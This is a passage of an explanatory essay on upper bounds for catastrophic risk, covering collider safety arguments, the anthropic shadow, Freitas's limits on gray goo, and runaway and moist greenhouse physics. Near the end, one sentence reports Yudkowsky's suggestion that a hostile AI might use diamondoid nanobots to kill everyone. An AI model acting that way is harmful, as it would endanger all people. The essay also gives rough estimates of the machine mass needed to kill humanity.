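They multiplied this by an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time. If τ is short, few late-forming planets ever have observers, and nearly all observers live on planets much older than the Earth. With a τ of 1.1 billion years, the chance of being on a planet that formed as late as the Earth is 0.1 percent. They concluded with 99.9 percent confidence that such catastrophes happen less than once per billion years.

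The Brookhaven physicists had estimated that nature would trigger these disasters at least a thousand times as often as colliders. Combining the two figures gives a risk from colliders of less than 10⁻¹² a year. This limit holds only if the Brookhaven estimate is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg later argued that flaws in such reasoning can matter more than the tiny probabilities it produces.

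Kent objected in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that the Earth's formation date provides no evidence about most of the catastrophes Tegmark and Bostrom discussed. Hostile robots colonising space, for instance, would be more likely to attack existing planets than to wait for new ones to form. In a revised version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thanked Kent for finding loopholes and used the formation date only for scenarios, such as vacuum decay, that other evidence can't exclude.

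Kent had raised the separate question of how small a bound needs to be, with reference to RHIC, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*. The limit of one disaster in 500 million years allows an average of 12 deaths a year in a population of six billion. A limit of 10⁻¹² a year allows less than 0.01 in a population of eight billion. These are upper limits and the true risk may be zero, but a bound that would satisfy an engineer may be too weak when everyone's life is at stake.

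### How long people have survived

The same approach gives a limit on the risk of human extinction from all natural causes together. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, started from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the chance of extinction is μ each year, the chance of surviving t years is about

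e^(−μt)

At a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, μt is 14.3 and the chance of lasting 200,000 years is about 0.6 in a million. At 1 in 87,000, μt is 2.3 and the chance is about one in ten. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore consider a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000 almost certainly too high and 1 in 87,000 probably too high. If the count starts with the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, the yearly risk that gives a one-in-ten chance of survival drops to 1 in 870,000.

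These figures are upper limits on the risk, and the actual risk could be far lower. Their advantage is that they include natural dangers nobody has thought of, unlike estimates based on a list of known hazards such as asteroids and volcanoes.

Other evidence is consistent with these limits. One of the higher estimates of the mammal extinction rate is about 1 in 560,000 per species per year. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. There have been eighteen mass extinctions in 541 million years, or one every 30 million years. Very large volcanic eruptions may happen every 17,000 years, which is close to the weakest limit. But people survived the worst eruption of the past two million years, about 74,000 years ago, and there is little sign that it drove other species to extinction.

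### The anthropic shadow

Using human survival as evidence of safety also faces the objection that only survivors can study the record. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that the historical record makes deadly natural disasters look rarer than they are.

Suppose 200 planets like the Earth each have a 50 percent chance of a huge eruption that early humans have a 10 percent chance of surviving. The eruption happens on 100 planets, and people survive on 10 of those. Together with the 100 planets that had no eruption, that leaves 110 with people on them. Only 10 of the 110, or 9 percent, have an eruption in their past, so anyone who estimated the chance of an eruption from this record would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. If the eruption always killed everyone, no inhabited planet would have one in its past, however likely eruptions were.

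Ćirković and colleagues say this bias affects estimates based on the Earth's own record of events such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. Evidence from elsewhere can help correct it. For example, astronomers can count asteroids directly, and that count doesn't depend on which ones have hit the Earth.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much the bias could weaken their limits. They assumed that, after *Homo sapiens* appeared, some further development had to happen before people could study their own past. If that development happens by chance at a constant rate, the limits change by less than a factor of two, however slow the rate. If extinction usually came within 1,000 years, most of the few populations that survived long enough to do science would have reached that point in about 1,000 years, so their history would be much shorter than the one humans actually have.

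The bias becomes severe only if science almost never develops early. If it always took 200,000 years, every scientist would look back on at least 200,000 years of survival, so that record would not be evidence about the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. If extinctions occurred once every 10,000 years on average, the chance of lasting 200,000 years would be about one in 500 million. The bias could explain human survival at that rate only if the chance of science developing much sooner were even smaller. Yet people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

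Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, goes further and argues that the shadow doesn't bias estimates from the historical record at all. The argument depends largely on whether people may treat their own existence as evidence. Suppose that an eruption would kill everyone, and that the chance of one in the past million years was either zero or one half. Anyone alive to check the record will find no eruption in either case, but if the chance was one half, then half the time nobody would be alive to check. If being alive counts as evidence, it favours the safer possibility by two to one, just as the lack of an eruption would for someone watching the Earth from outside. The reply from Snyder-Beattie and colleagues doesn't depend on this dispute, because they assume from the start that observers exist.

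### When the argument applies

The record of survival is evidence only about hazards that nature has already produced, and the natural version must match the artificial one in every way that affects the danger. For colliders, this meant finding natural collisions that would produce slow strangelets, and stars dense enough to stop black holes. A more powerful collider needs a new check. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, carried one out for a proposed 100 TeV machine and ruled out stable black holes with an electric charge.

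Some hazards are only partly natural. A new disease may come from an animal, as in the past, but aircraft can now carry it around the world. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that modern conditions would need to have multiplied the extinction risk from natural disease by at least 14 for it to exceed 1 in 1,000 per year, or by at least 870 under their strictest limit. We can't tell from the survival record whether the risk has grown that much, but anyone who claims it is that high would need to explain an increase of that size.

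Entirely new technology has no natural record. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and one in two. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that, on that estimate, if a nuclear war had a one in a thousand chance of causing extinction, the risk of extinction that year would have been more than four times their weakest upper limit on the annual risk from all natural causes combined.

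## Waste heat, scarce elements and self-replicating machines

A replicator is a machine or organism that builds copies of itself from materials around it. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer who popularised the idea of building things atom by atom, warned that artificial replicators might outcompete living ones. He wrote that tough artificial "bacteria" able to eat almost anything might spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This scenario became known as gray goo.

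Nobody has built a self-replicating machine that could consume the biosphere, so the case against this "gray goo" scenario has to rest on calculation rather than a record of survival. Robert Freitas, a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, made the first detailed attempt. His paper *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000) calculates limits on how fast such machines could spread through the living world and eat it. His best-known result is that machines working slowly enough to avoid notice would need about 20 months to finish.

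### Copying, spreading and feeding

Freitas estimated that the smallest workable machine would contain about 70 million atoms. With two arms that each place a million atoms a second, it might copy itself in about 100 seconds. If every new part goes to work at once, the total mass after t seconds is

M = M₀e^(t/τ)

where M₀ is the starting mass and τ is the copying time. One machine weighs 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms, and the carbon in all living things could supply about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of machines. Growing from one figure to the other takes 76 copying times, or about two hours.

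Bacteria that divided every 20 minutes without interruption would outweigh all other life in about a day and a half. This never happens because bacteria can digest only certain foods and need the right temperature and acidity. We can therefore infer little about the danger of a self-replicating machine from its copying time unless we also know what else limits its growth.

Tiny machines would drift at about the speed of the wind, roughly 10 metres per second, and would need about 30 days to cover the Earth from a single starting point. An attacker could cut this to six hours by releasing them at 10,000 evenly spaced sites, so distance would slow an attack much less than an accident.

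The need for energy rules out the version of the scenario in which the machines burrow down and consume the planet itself. Radioactivity in ordinary rock supplies less than 3 × 10⁻⁷ watts per cubic metre, and the machines would need at least 10⁵, more than 300 billion times as much. On the surface, machines made of silicon and metals could live on rock and sunlight, but Freitas calculated that they would take at least 2.6 years to match the total mass of all living things. Living matter is a much richer target because it supplies both carbon and fuel.

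Scarce elements would slow the machines further. Sulphur makes up 3.65 to 7.98 percent of the machine parts in existing designs, but only about 0.2 percent of the human body, which Freitas used to represent living matter. A machine would have to process 19 to 41 times its weight in living matter to collect enough sulphur, and he assumed that copying would take longer by the same factor. A 41-fold delay would stretch the two hours to only three and a half days, and a designer could choose materials that need less sulphur. The shortage would also leave fewer machines at the end, but each would have destroyed more living matter.

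Plants would grow back faster than very slow self-replicating machines could remove them. Freitas estimated that such machines would have to remove between 0.4 and 10 percent of the world's living matter each year to outpace regrowth.

### The heat of building

The tightest limit Freitas found was waste heat. Building the machines releases heat, which upsets the Earth's energy balance. If the machines give off P watts, the surface warms until

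4πR²εσT⁴ = S + P

where R is the Earth's radius, ε is 0.97 (a measure of how well the surface radiates), σ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant, and S is the incoming sunlight, 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts. With no machines, this gives a temperature of 281 K, or 8 °C. The formula leaves out clouds and the greenhouse effect, so it is only a rough guide. At 285 K the Earth would shed about 10¹⁶ watts more than at 281 K, and at 300 K about 5 × 10¹⁶ watts more.

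Freitas used Drexler's estimate that building with carbon-rich materials releases about 100 megajoules per kilogram of product if the designer makes no special effort to save energy. He multiplied this by 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, his figure for all living matter, to get 5 × 10²³ joules. At 10¹⁶ watts, the Earth would need 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 20 months, to get rid of that much heat.

Freitas's calculation counts too much mass. The 100 MJ applies to each kilogram of finished machine, and the machines could weigh at most 23 percent as much as the living matter, because only 23 percent of that matter is carbon. Half of the machines would be built in the last doubling, which would release about 6 × 10²² joules, a little over a ninth of what Freitas assumed. Burning all living matter would release a similar amount, only about 10²³ joules, so the machines could not get Freitas's 5 × 10²³ joules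 from their food. They could make up the difference with sunlight, but that sunlight would have warmed the Earth anyway.

The correction shortens every time that Freitas gives for the last doubling:

| Surface temperature | Freitas, 100 MJ/kg | Corrected for mass, 100 MJ/kg | Freitas, 0.1 MJ/kg |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 285 K (12 °C) | 19 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
| 300 K (27 °C) | 4 months | 13 days | 3 hours |
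| 373 K (100 °C) | 16 days | 2 days | about 20 minutes |

All the earlier doublings together release about as much heat as the last one, so the whole conversion takes roughly twice as long as the corrected figures. At 285 K that is about four months instead of 20. If the true mass of living matter is half what Freitas assumed, the times halve again.

The last column uses Drexler's estimate of what might be possible in theory, with chemical steps that waste almost no energy. Freitas estimated that the last doubling in that case would take about 1,000 seconds, with the Earth just at the boiling point of water. He knew of no design that could achieve it.

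Waste heat limits the rate of conversion, but it wouldn't stop the machines or change the outcome. Freitas chose the 285 K ceiling because he thought 4 °C was about the smallest warming that climatologists would notice immediately, not because the machines couldn't withstand more. Machines that didn't need to hide could run hotter, up to about the boiling point of water, and people would die long before temperatures got that high.

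A designer might also raise this limit by finding a way to carry heat away from the machines. Freitas assumed that most of the heat would stay close to them, because wood and still air conduct it poorly. The oceans, however, could absorb 10²³ joules and warm by only about a hundredth of a degree.

A stricter limit applies to people who want to keep the current climate, but it would not restrain gray goo. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, suggested that all human machinery should release no more than about 10¹⁵ watts, enough for about 10 kilograms of constantly running nanorobots per person.

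### Killing without converting

Freitas calculated the heat from turning living matter into machines, but a disaster doesn't require that. In *New paper on Grey Goo problem*, a message to an internet mailing list, McCluskey (2000) pointed out that the machines could cut living things into pieces and leave most of the chemistry for later. He estimated that if they turned only a tenth of what they destroyed into new machines, destruction could spread about ten times as fast. He thought the limit should be based on the least energy needed to kill, including the energy needed to build the machines.

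In his paper's section on deliberate attacks, Freitas considers machines that multiply quietly and then attack their victims. He estimates that five trillion of them, each about two thousandths of a millimetre across, could kill a person in one second. Together they would weigh about 42 grams. Scaled up to 8 billion people, his figures give about 340,000 tonnes of machines. At 100 MJ per kilogram, building them would release 3.4 × 10¹⁶ joules, which is about as much energy as humanity uses in half an hour. A heat limit that might delay the conversion of the biosphere for months would therefore do almost nothing to delay human extinction.

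To counter this attack, Freitas proposed that each person carry about 100 billion monitoring robots, which would inspect every cell in the body once a day. A milligram of the attacking machines would take about 60 years to kill someone, so there would be time to remove them if doctors could find them that early.

### Detection and defence

Freitas's reassurance depends on people noticing the machines and destroying them. He lists "our determination and readiness to stop them" as the most important limit. This is a claim about human behaviour, which an argument from natural limits is not supposed to rely on.

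In another mailing-list message, *Freitas on Gray Goo*, Finney (2000) praised Freitas's numbers but criticized his conclusion. He called the 20-month scenario absurd because it assumes that machines could eat most of the living world without anyone noticing. He also objected that Freitas gives defenders robots that could enter and inspect every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year, but has attackers use energy carelessly. Finney thought gray goo could destroy the world many times over before anyone finished such a defence. McCluskey added that people often detect AIDS, wildfires and invasions early and still suffer great harm.

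Bradbury (2000), in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, defended the paper, which he had reviewed before publication. On first reading, he had thought 20 months far too short and concluded that "we are all doomed". He changed his mind after considering possible defences. Wrecking a machine takes much less energy than building one atom by atom, so defenders with stockpiled radiation weapons might need only days or weeks. But he agreed that the extra months would make little difference if nobody had prepared.

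The warning could be much shorter than 20 months. Freitas also considered "gray dust", airborne machines that build themselves from carbon dioxide, water vapour and nitrogen and run on sunlight. The heat limit hardly applies to them, because they use energy that would have warmed the Earth anyway. Their growth would slow only when they were thick enough to block the sun. Ignoring the time needed to spread, Freitas calculated that one machine could multiply to that point in two days. He thought instruments could detect the dust at 1 percent of that thickness, about three and a half hours before it blocked the sun. Detectors a million times as sensitive would lengthen the warning only to about 14 hours, because the dust multiplies so quickly.

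To clear the dust from the atmosphere, Freitas proposed a fleet of robots carrying a net as wide as the Earth. The fleet would weigh about 88,000 tonnes and take 24 hours to sweep the atmosphere once. If it had been built in advance, but only then, it could catch up with the dust after the sky went dark, because the dust would then grow at a steady rate. The computer scientist Bill Joy found this defence as frightening as the threat. Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, quotes his complaint that such a shield seemed "so outlandishly dangerous" that he couldn't imagine anyone trying to deploy it.

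### How much heat copying requires

The heat limit is only as reliable as the figure of 100 MJ per kilogram. Finney objected that this figure describes designs that don't prioritize saving energy, whereas a machine that had to hide would need to save it. At 10 MJ per kilogram, Freitas's estimate of seven months for a complete takeover at 300 K would shrink to three weeks. Finney also noted that plants use 38 MJ per kilogram of carbon, by Freitas's own estimate. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because 38 MJ is roughly the energy plants store in the carbon, not the heat they waste. Bradbury replied that early machines would be less efficient than living things, and that he knew of no evidence that a replicator could be both efficient and fast.

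Bacteria provide some evidence that a fast replicator can release much less heat than Freitas assumed. Figures in England (2012), a preprint of *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, imply that *E. coli* growing in a rich broth, where it can divide every 20 minutes, releases about 5 MJ for each kilogram of new dry matter. That is a twentieth of the figure Freitas used. However, the broth supplies ready-made amino acids, so growth is easier for the bacterium than for a machine that makes diamond out of leaves.

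Jeremy England, a physicist at MIT, wanted to know how much cooler it could possibly run. In the final version of the paper, England (2013) derived a minimum from the second law of thermodynamics. A process that is very unlikely to run backwards has to produce a lot of entropy, usually by giving off heat. In symbols,

Q/kT + ΔS ≥ ln(1/p)

where Q is the heat released, kT is the typical energy of random thermal motion, ΔS is the change in the system's internal entropy (in units of k), and p is the chance that the process reverses itself in the same length of time.

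For a dividing bacterium, p is the chance that the new cell turns back into the food it came from. England estimated an upper limit for p from the peptide bonds that hold proteins together. A cell has about 1.6 billion of these bonds, and each lasts about 600 years before it breaks by itself. The logarithm of the chance that they all break within 20 minutes is about −38 per bond. The cell must therefore release at least about 38 kT per bond, less a small correction for internal entropy. It releases about 220 kT per bond, or about six times the minimum.

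The MIT News article *How quickly can a bacterium grow* also gives six as the published paper's figure. The preprint had put the bacterium within a factor of three of the limit because it counted the improbability of disintegration twice.

This result is the best support for the claim that evolution has already brought replication close to its physical limits. However, Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, disputes the usual reading of England's work as a universal law connecting heat with the rates at which replicators multiply and decay. Suppose that each replicator copies itself at a rate g and turns back into its raw materials at a rate δ. For a population of n, the entropy σ produced in making each replicator would have to satisfy

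σ ≥ ln(g/δ) + ln n

The right-hand side grows without limit as the population grows, but a real replicator produces a finite amount of entropy, so no replicator can keep both rates constant. Real organisms usually decay into waste products that differ from their raw materials, and the speed of that decay places no general limit on the heat released by copying.

Kolchinsky and the mathematical physicist David Ruelle both accept the theory that England started from. Ruelle's *Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015) derives England's basic relation in a different way and finds that it rests on "serious physical ideas". The second law does require some minimum heat for copying, but the factor of six is a rough estimate for one bacterium in one kind of broth, and a replicator made of other materials would have a different minimum.

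Even if the factor of six were exact, it would offer little comfort. Overheating isn't what has kept bacteria from covering the Earth. A replicator that copied itself no faster or more efficiently than *E. coli* could still be extremely dangerous if it could eat many more things and nothing could eat it. Bradbury took reassurance from the fact that no single organism has ever taken over the living world, but that fact, like the rarity of extinction by disease, describes only evolved organisms.

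### Whether anyone could build the machines

Drexler imagined rigid arms that would hold reactive molecules and press them into place. The chemist Richard Smalley, who debated him in print, objected that controlling a reaction this precisely requires a large, carefully arranged group of atoms around it, which amounts to an enzyme. Drexler's supporters reply that Smalley refuted an unworkable design that Drexler had not proposed.

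In *Grey goo is unlikely*, the blogger bhauth (2023) argues that adding carbon atoms to diamond at ordinary temperatures requires chemicals so reactive that the work must happen in a vacuum. A microscopic machine couldn't maintain a vacuum, because gas would leak in whenever the machine took in material. Without liquid, its parts would also stick together. If the machine were full of water instead, it would need flexible enzymes to drive its reactions, and these shake too violently at room temperature for a rigid arm to place anything accurately. A machine with a diamond shell also couldn't divide, because it would have no way to remove carbon atoms from the shell. bhauth concludes that any machine that worked would need most of the equipment of a living cell, and that the rigid arms would add nothing useful.

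Readers challenged several of these steps. One asked what was wrong with the carbon-placing tools that researchers have already simulated, which don't resemble enzymes. Another said that bhauth takes the problems one at a time, although a designer could change several things at once. For example, a machine could send electrical or mechanical power through the wall of a vacuum chamber without letting in gas. The same reader found it plausible that gray goo would multiply more slowly than the best biological replicators.

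These are serious engineering objections, but they are weaker than a limit such as the conservation of energy. They show that the known designs have problems, but can't show that every possible design does. bhauth doesn't think evolution has perfected everything, and claims to have designed a way to capture carbon dioxide more efficiently than plants do.

Experiments have settled little. The computational physicist titotal (2023) reviewed the field in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, after the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that a hostile AI might use such machines to kill everyone. titotal looked at the Nanofactory Collaboration, a project led by Freitas and Ralph Merkle that had hoped to be assembling complex structures on a large scale by 2023 and selling nanofactories by 2030. Every publication on the project's list appeared to be theoretical or computational. The project had much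 less money than it wanted, so its slow progress is only weak evidence that the goal is impossible.

Drexler came to think that nobody needed free-living replicators. In a 2004 paper that Freitas quotes, Drexler and Chris Phoenix argue that factories could make the same products safely. The Nanofactory Collaboration describes one that might fit on a desk and would need simple hydrocarbons, electricity and cooling. Such a factory could not escape and gather its own raw materials. Phoenix and Drexler thought that someone could still build a dangerous replicator, though "with great difficulty and little incentive", and they wanted governments to prohibit it.

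Their argument suggests that an accident is much less likely, because a machine that lives in the wild has to move, protect itself, digest varied food, build parts and carry its own instructions. Nobody is likely to combine all five abilities by mistake. The argument is less reassuring about someone who wants to cause a catastrophe. Freitas quotes the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, an advocacy group, which saw no risk of accidental gray goo but added that the laws of physics do not appear to rule out gray goo itself.

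Such a person might not need diamond. One reader replied to titotal that highly engineered bacteria could do the job. The objections about vacuum, rigid arms and diamond shells don't apply to bacteria, which already copy themselves in the wild.

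## Outgoing heat and the runaway greenhouse

Freitas's heat limit on gray goo relies on a hotter Earth always radiating more heat. But in a hot, wet atmosphere, water vapour caps the heat that can escape to space. A planet that absorbs more sunlight than this cap keeps warming until its oceans have evaporated, a process called a runaway greenhouse. This probably happened to Venus, and some prominent scientists have warned that burning fossil fuels could make it happen on Earth.

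### The warning about Venus

In his 2009 book *Storms of My Grandchildren*, the NASA climate scientist James Hansen wrote that burning all the oil, gas and coal would bring a substantial chance of a runaway greenhouse. If people also burned the tar sands and tar shale, he thought it "a dead certainty". Goldblatt and Watson (2012) set out to test that claim in *The Runaway Greenhouse*, a review of the physics. The physicist Stephen Hawking made a similar claim to the BBC in 2017, saying that President Trump's withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement could make the Earth like Venus, "with a temperature of 250 degrees, and raining sulphuric acid" (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2017).

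In *Making Things Clearer*, Hansen (2013) corrected his book's statement that the tropical ocean would boil. He explained that Venus is so hot because its atmosphere holds about 90 times as much gas as the Earth's, nearly all of it carbon dioxide. On Earth, rain and rock weathering carry carbon dioxide to the sea floor as long as there is an ocean. Losing the ocean to space would take at least hundreds of millions of years, and volcanoes would then need still longer to fill the air with carbon dioxide.

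In *Runaway Climate*, a draft chapter of a new book, Hansen (2026) calls the 2009 discussion flawed. His climate model had broken down at 16 times the normal carbon dioxide because some of its approximations don't work in such extreme conditions, but he had taken the failure as a sign of a runaway. A simpler model, which his colleague Gary Russell built to handle extreme climates, did not produce a runaway. Hansen still thinks burning all the fossil fuels quickly could threaten humanity's existence.

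### Why a moist atmosphere can emit only so much heat

People often imagine a runaway as ordinary feedback that gets out of hand. Warm air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas, so warming causes more warming. But a feedback can be strong and still settle down. If each degree of warming causes another half a degree, which causes another quarter, the total comes to two degrees. In general, doubling the carbon dioxide in the air warms the Earth by

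ΔT = 1.2 °C / (1 − g)

where g is the share of the final warming that comes from feedbacks. Hansen puts g between 0.7 and 0.75, which gives 4 to 4.8 °C. Most estimates are lower, at around 3 °C. The warming would run away only if g reached 1, which requires something more than ordinary feedback.

Today, much of the Earth's heat escapes directly from the ground at infrared wavelengths of about 8 to 13 micrometres, where water vapour absorbs little. When the ground warms, more heat leaves through this "window" and the planet returns to balance. With enough vapour in the air, the window closes and only air high up can radiate to space.

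The temperature of that high air hardly depends on the temperature of the ground. Heat escapes to space from the level that has a certain amount of vapour above it. In an atmosphere made almost entirely of saturated water vapour, the amount above any level depends on the vapour pressure there, which depends only on the temperature. The radiating level therefore always has the same temperature. If the ground gets hotter, more of the ocean evaporates and adds vapour at the bottom of the atmosphere, but the radiating air stays as cool as before.

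Goldblatt, Robinson and colleagues (2013), in *Low simulated radiation limit for runaway greenhouse climates*, calculated that an atmosphere thick with water vapour can emit at most 282 watts per square metre. An ideal radiator emits that much at 266 K, or −7 °C. Other estimates of the limit range from 276, which *Absence of a Runaway Greenhouse Limit on Lava Planets* (2025) cites from recent work, to 310, which was standard in the 1980s. If the planet absorbs more than this limit, its surface has to reach at least 1,400 K before enough heat can escape at shorter wavelengths, around 4 micrometres, where water vapour absorbs less.

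Heat from any source counts towards the limit, not only sunlight. *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon* (2026) describes planets that would be safe from their star's light alone but cross the limit because tides also heat them from inside. Waste heat from machines would have the same effect. The Earth absorbs 240 watts per square metre, and about 42 more would bring it to the limit. Over the whole planet, that is 2 × 10¹⁶ watts, about a thousand times as much as humanity uses. Freitas's figures for a surface at 300 K or above rely on the Earth being able to shed at least 5 × 10¹⁶ watts of extra heat, which it probably couldn't do through a moist atmosphere.

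### Why carbon dioxide does little to close the gap

Carbon dioxide warms the ground without adding to the energy the Earth has to emit. Once energy balance returns, the Earth still emits only 240 watts per square metre, well short of the limit of 282. Goldblatt and Watson conclude that adding carbon dioxide therefore can't cause a runaway by itself. They cite calculations from the 1980s in which even 100 bar of carbon dioxide, a hundred times the pressure of today's atmosphere, did not bring the Earth to that limit.

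Carbon dioxide lowers the limit only slightly. *How does the background atmosphere affect the onset of the runaway greenhouse?* (2021) explains that water vapour in hot air already absorbs most of the radiation that carbon dioxide would absorb. When Goldblatt and colleagues made 1 percent of their steam atmosphere carbon dioxide, the limit fell by only 2 watts per square metre. Ammonia absorbs strongly in the window, and 1 percent of it lowered the limit by 6 watts per square metre. Such gases would matter mainly if someone released them on purpose.

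The Earth could also reach the limit by reflecting less sunlight. It now reflects about 30 percent, and Goldblatt and Watson calculate that this would have to fall to 16 percent, which would add about 45 watts per square metre. Turning all the land into dark ocean would add 5 and removing every low cloud would add 25, so both together would still be too little.

### Why the margin is smaller than it looks

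The 282 watts per square metre that a hot, steamy Earth could emit is only about 1.2 times the 240 that the Earth absorbs from sunlight today. But 240 is the wrong figure for this comparison, because the extra water vapour would absorb some of the infrared part of sunlight. Using better data on water vapour, Goldblatt and colleagues found that a steam atmosphere without clouds would absorb 294 watts per square metre, up from an earlier estimate of 222. That is more than it could emit, so an Earth whose oceans had already turned to steam could stay that way under today's Sun.

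The simplified climate model in *Gen-EBM* (2026) supports this result. At the Earth's present distance from the Sun, the model allows either a temperate climate or a hot one that follows a runaway. The hot climate remains possible 7 percent farther from the Sun.

What matters, then, is how hard it is to get from one climate to the other. If something warms the temperate Earth, it emits more heat than it absorbs and cools down again. Because the air is still mostly nitrogen at this stage, its emission can rise above 282 watts per square metre for a while. Goldblatt and colleagues call the resulting excess of outgoing heat the "hump of stability", and carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases shrink it:

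| Scenario | Carbon dioxide | Height of the hump |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before industry | 287 ppm | 24 W/m² |
| High emissions, year 2100 | 936 ppm | 18 W/m² |
| Rapid burning of the large fossil reservoirs | 3,000 ppm | 8 W/m² |
| Arbitrarily high | 30,000 ppm | none |

Burning the large fossil reservoirs would therefore remove two thirds of the hump. These figures come from a model of a single column of air with no real clouds, in which Goldblatt and colleagues imitated low clouds by making the ground more reflective. Real clouds reflect about 50 watts per square metre of sunlight and trap about 26 watts per square metre of outgoing heat, so a large change in cloud cover could matter as much as the carbon dioxide. Low clouds mainly cool the Earth and high clouds mainly warm it. Goldblatt and colleagues suspect that high clouds would increase most in a hotter climate, but they call this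 speculative.

Scientists also poorly understand how regions of drier air would change as the Earth warmed. These regions let heat escape. Goldblatt and Watson note that if the air over the tropics were saturated with water vapour, the tropics would already be in a local runaway.

Goldblatt and colleagues still think people are unlikely to cause a runaway greenhouse, mainly because of evidence from the past. In the Eocene, which began about 56 million years ago, the air held a few thousand parts per million of carbon dioxide and the Earth was about 10 °C warmer than now. No runaway followed, even though the Sun was only 1 percent dimmer than today. But they acknowledge that only survivors can study this record, and that we can't tell from it how close the Earth came to a runaway.

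### What three-dimensional models found

Unlike models of a single column of air, three-dimensional climate models can simulate how winds spread water vapour and where clouds form. Their treatment of clouds is still approximate. Sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere, including the part that the Earth reflects, averages about 340 watts per square metre over the globe. *Impacts of UV Radiation from an AGN on Planetary Atmospheres* (2024) cites a 2013 model in which a runaway began at the equivalent of 375 watts per square metre.

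Chaverot, Bolmont and Turbet (2023), in *First exploration of the runaway greenhouse transition with a GCM*, simulated a planet going through a runaway greenhouse transition. They increased the sunlight in steps until the runaway began, which happened at 375 watts per square metre with 376 ppm of carbon dioxide and at 400 with none. They weren't looking for the exact threshold, but 375 is about 10 percent more sunlight than the Earth receives now, and the Sun will take about a billion years to brighten that much.

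They also tested whether a runaway could reverse. In a version without carbon dioxide, they let the surface heat to 369 K (96 °C) and then dimmed the Sun. At 375 watts per square metre the planet kept heating, but at 350 it cooled back to a temperate climate. The Earth now receives less than 350, so in this model a runaway that had not gone too far would reverse under today's Sun. This is consistent with the stable hot climate in *Gen-EBM*, where the planet has already completed its runaway.

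A runaway would also be slow to evaporate the oceans. The simulated planet absorbed about 12 watts per square metre more than it emitted during most of the evaporation. At that rate, an ocean as large as the Earth's would take nearly 20,000 years to evaporate. The slow evaporation wouldn't save anyone, because the surface warmed by about 80 °C in little more than the first century.

### The moist greenhouse

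The Earth could become far too hot for people without reaching the emission limit. In a "moist greenhouse", water vapour makes up a large part of the lower atmosphere and also reaches the stratosphere above it. Today, a very cold layer between the two freezes out nearly all the rising vapour. As the surface warms, this cold trap moves up into thinner air and lets more vapour through. In Goldblatt and Watson's simple model, raising the surface temperature from 290 K (17 °C) to 330 K (57 °C) puts 21 times as much water into the stratosphere. Chemicals made from that water could destroy the ozone layer, and the ocean would very slowly escape to space as hydrogen.

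Unlike a runaway, a moist greenhouse is a stable climate, and reaching it requires only enough warming, which greenhouse gases can supply. Goldblatt and Watson say theory doesn't rule out a moist greenhouse, and they think the physically correct way to read Hansen's 2009 warning is as a warning about one.

Nobody knows how much carbon dioxide it would take. Goldblatt and Watson cite a 1986 estimate of more than 10,000 ppm. *The Role of Tectonic Luck in Long-Term Habitability of Abiotic Earth-like Planets* (2025) reports that the threshold is still disputed and that several studies put it as low as 6 millibars, or about 6,000 ppm.

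The lowest figure comes from Popp and colleagues (2016), whose model Chaverot and colleagues compare with their own. Popp and colleagues simulated a planet covered entirely by ocean, with no sea ice. At 770 ppm of carbon dioxide, its climate stayed somewhat like the Earth's. At 1,520 ppm, it jumped to a state with an average surface temperature above 330 K and a wet stratosphere. Clouds caused the jump by trapping more heat as the tropical winds weakened. When Popp and colleagues cut the carbon dioxide back to 770 ppm, the planet stayed hot.

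This result probably exaggerates the danger to the real Earth, because the simulated planet started about 6 °C warmer. Popp and colleagues estimated that carbon dioxide would have to quadruple to make up that difference in a more Earth-like version of their model, which would put the Earth's threshold at about 6,000 ppm. The Earth-like version stayed stable at 4,480 ppm and became unstable somewhere below 8,960 ppm.

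Other models differ on whether a stable moist greenhouse exists. Chaverot and colleagues didn't find one, as their simulated planet went straight from a temperate climate to a runaway. They suspect the difference comes from how each model handles clouds and humidity in the stratosphere. *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (Haqq-Misra and Wolf, 2026) reviews two studies that used a third model. The climate stayed stable with 15.5 percent more sunlight than today in the first study, but shifted abruptly to a moist greenhouse at 12.5 percent more in the second.

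### How much carbon there is to burn

The stock of fossil carbon limits how far people could push the climate. Keeling and colleagues used a figure of 5,000 billion tonnes in their work on oxygen. If all of that carbon went into the air and stayed there, it would add about 2,350 ppm of carbon dioxide to the preindustrial 277 ppm, bringing the level to about 2,600 ppm. The real peak would be lower because the ocean and land would absorb some of the carbon.

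Reaching 10,000 ppm would take at least 20,000 billion tonnes, or four times the stock, and reaching 6,000 ppm would take about two and a half times the stock. These margins are small for such uncertain quantities. Reaching the 1,520 ppm that tipped the water-covered planet would take about half the stock.

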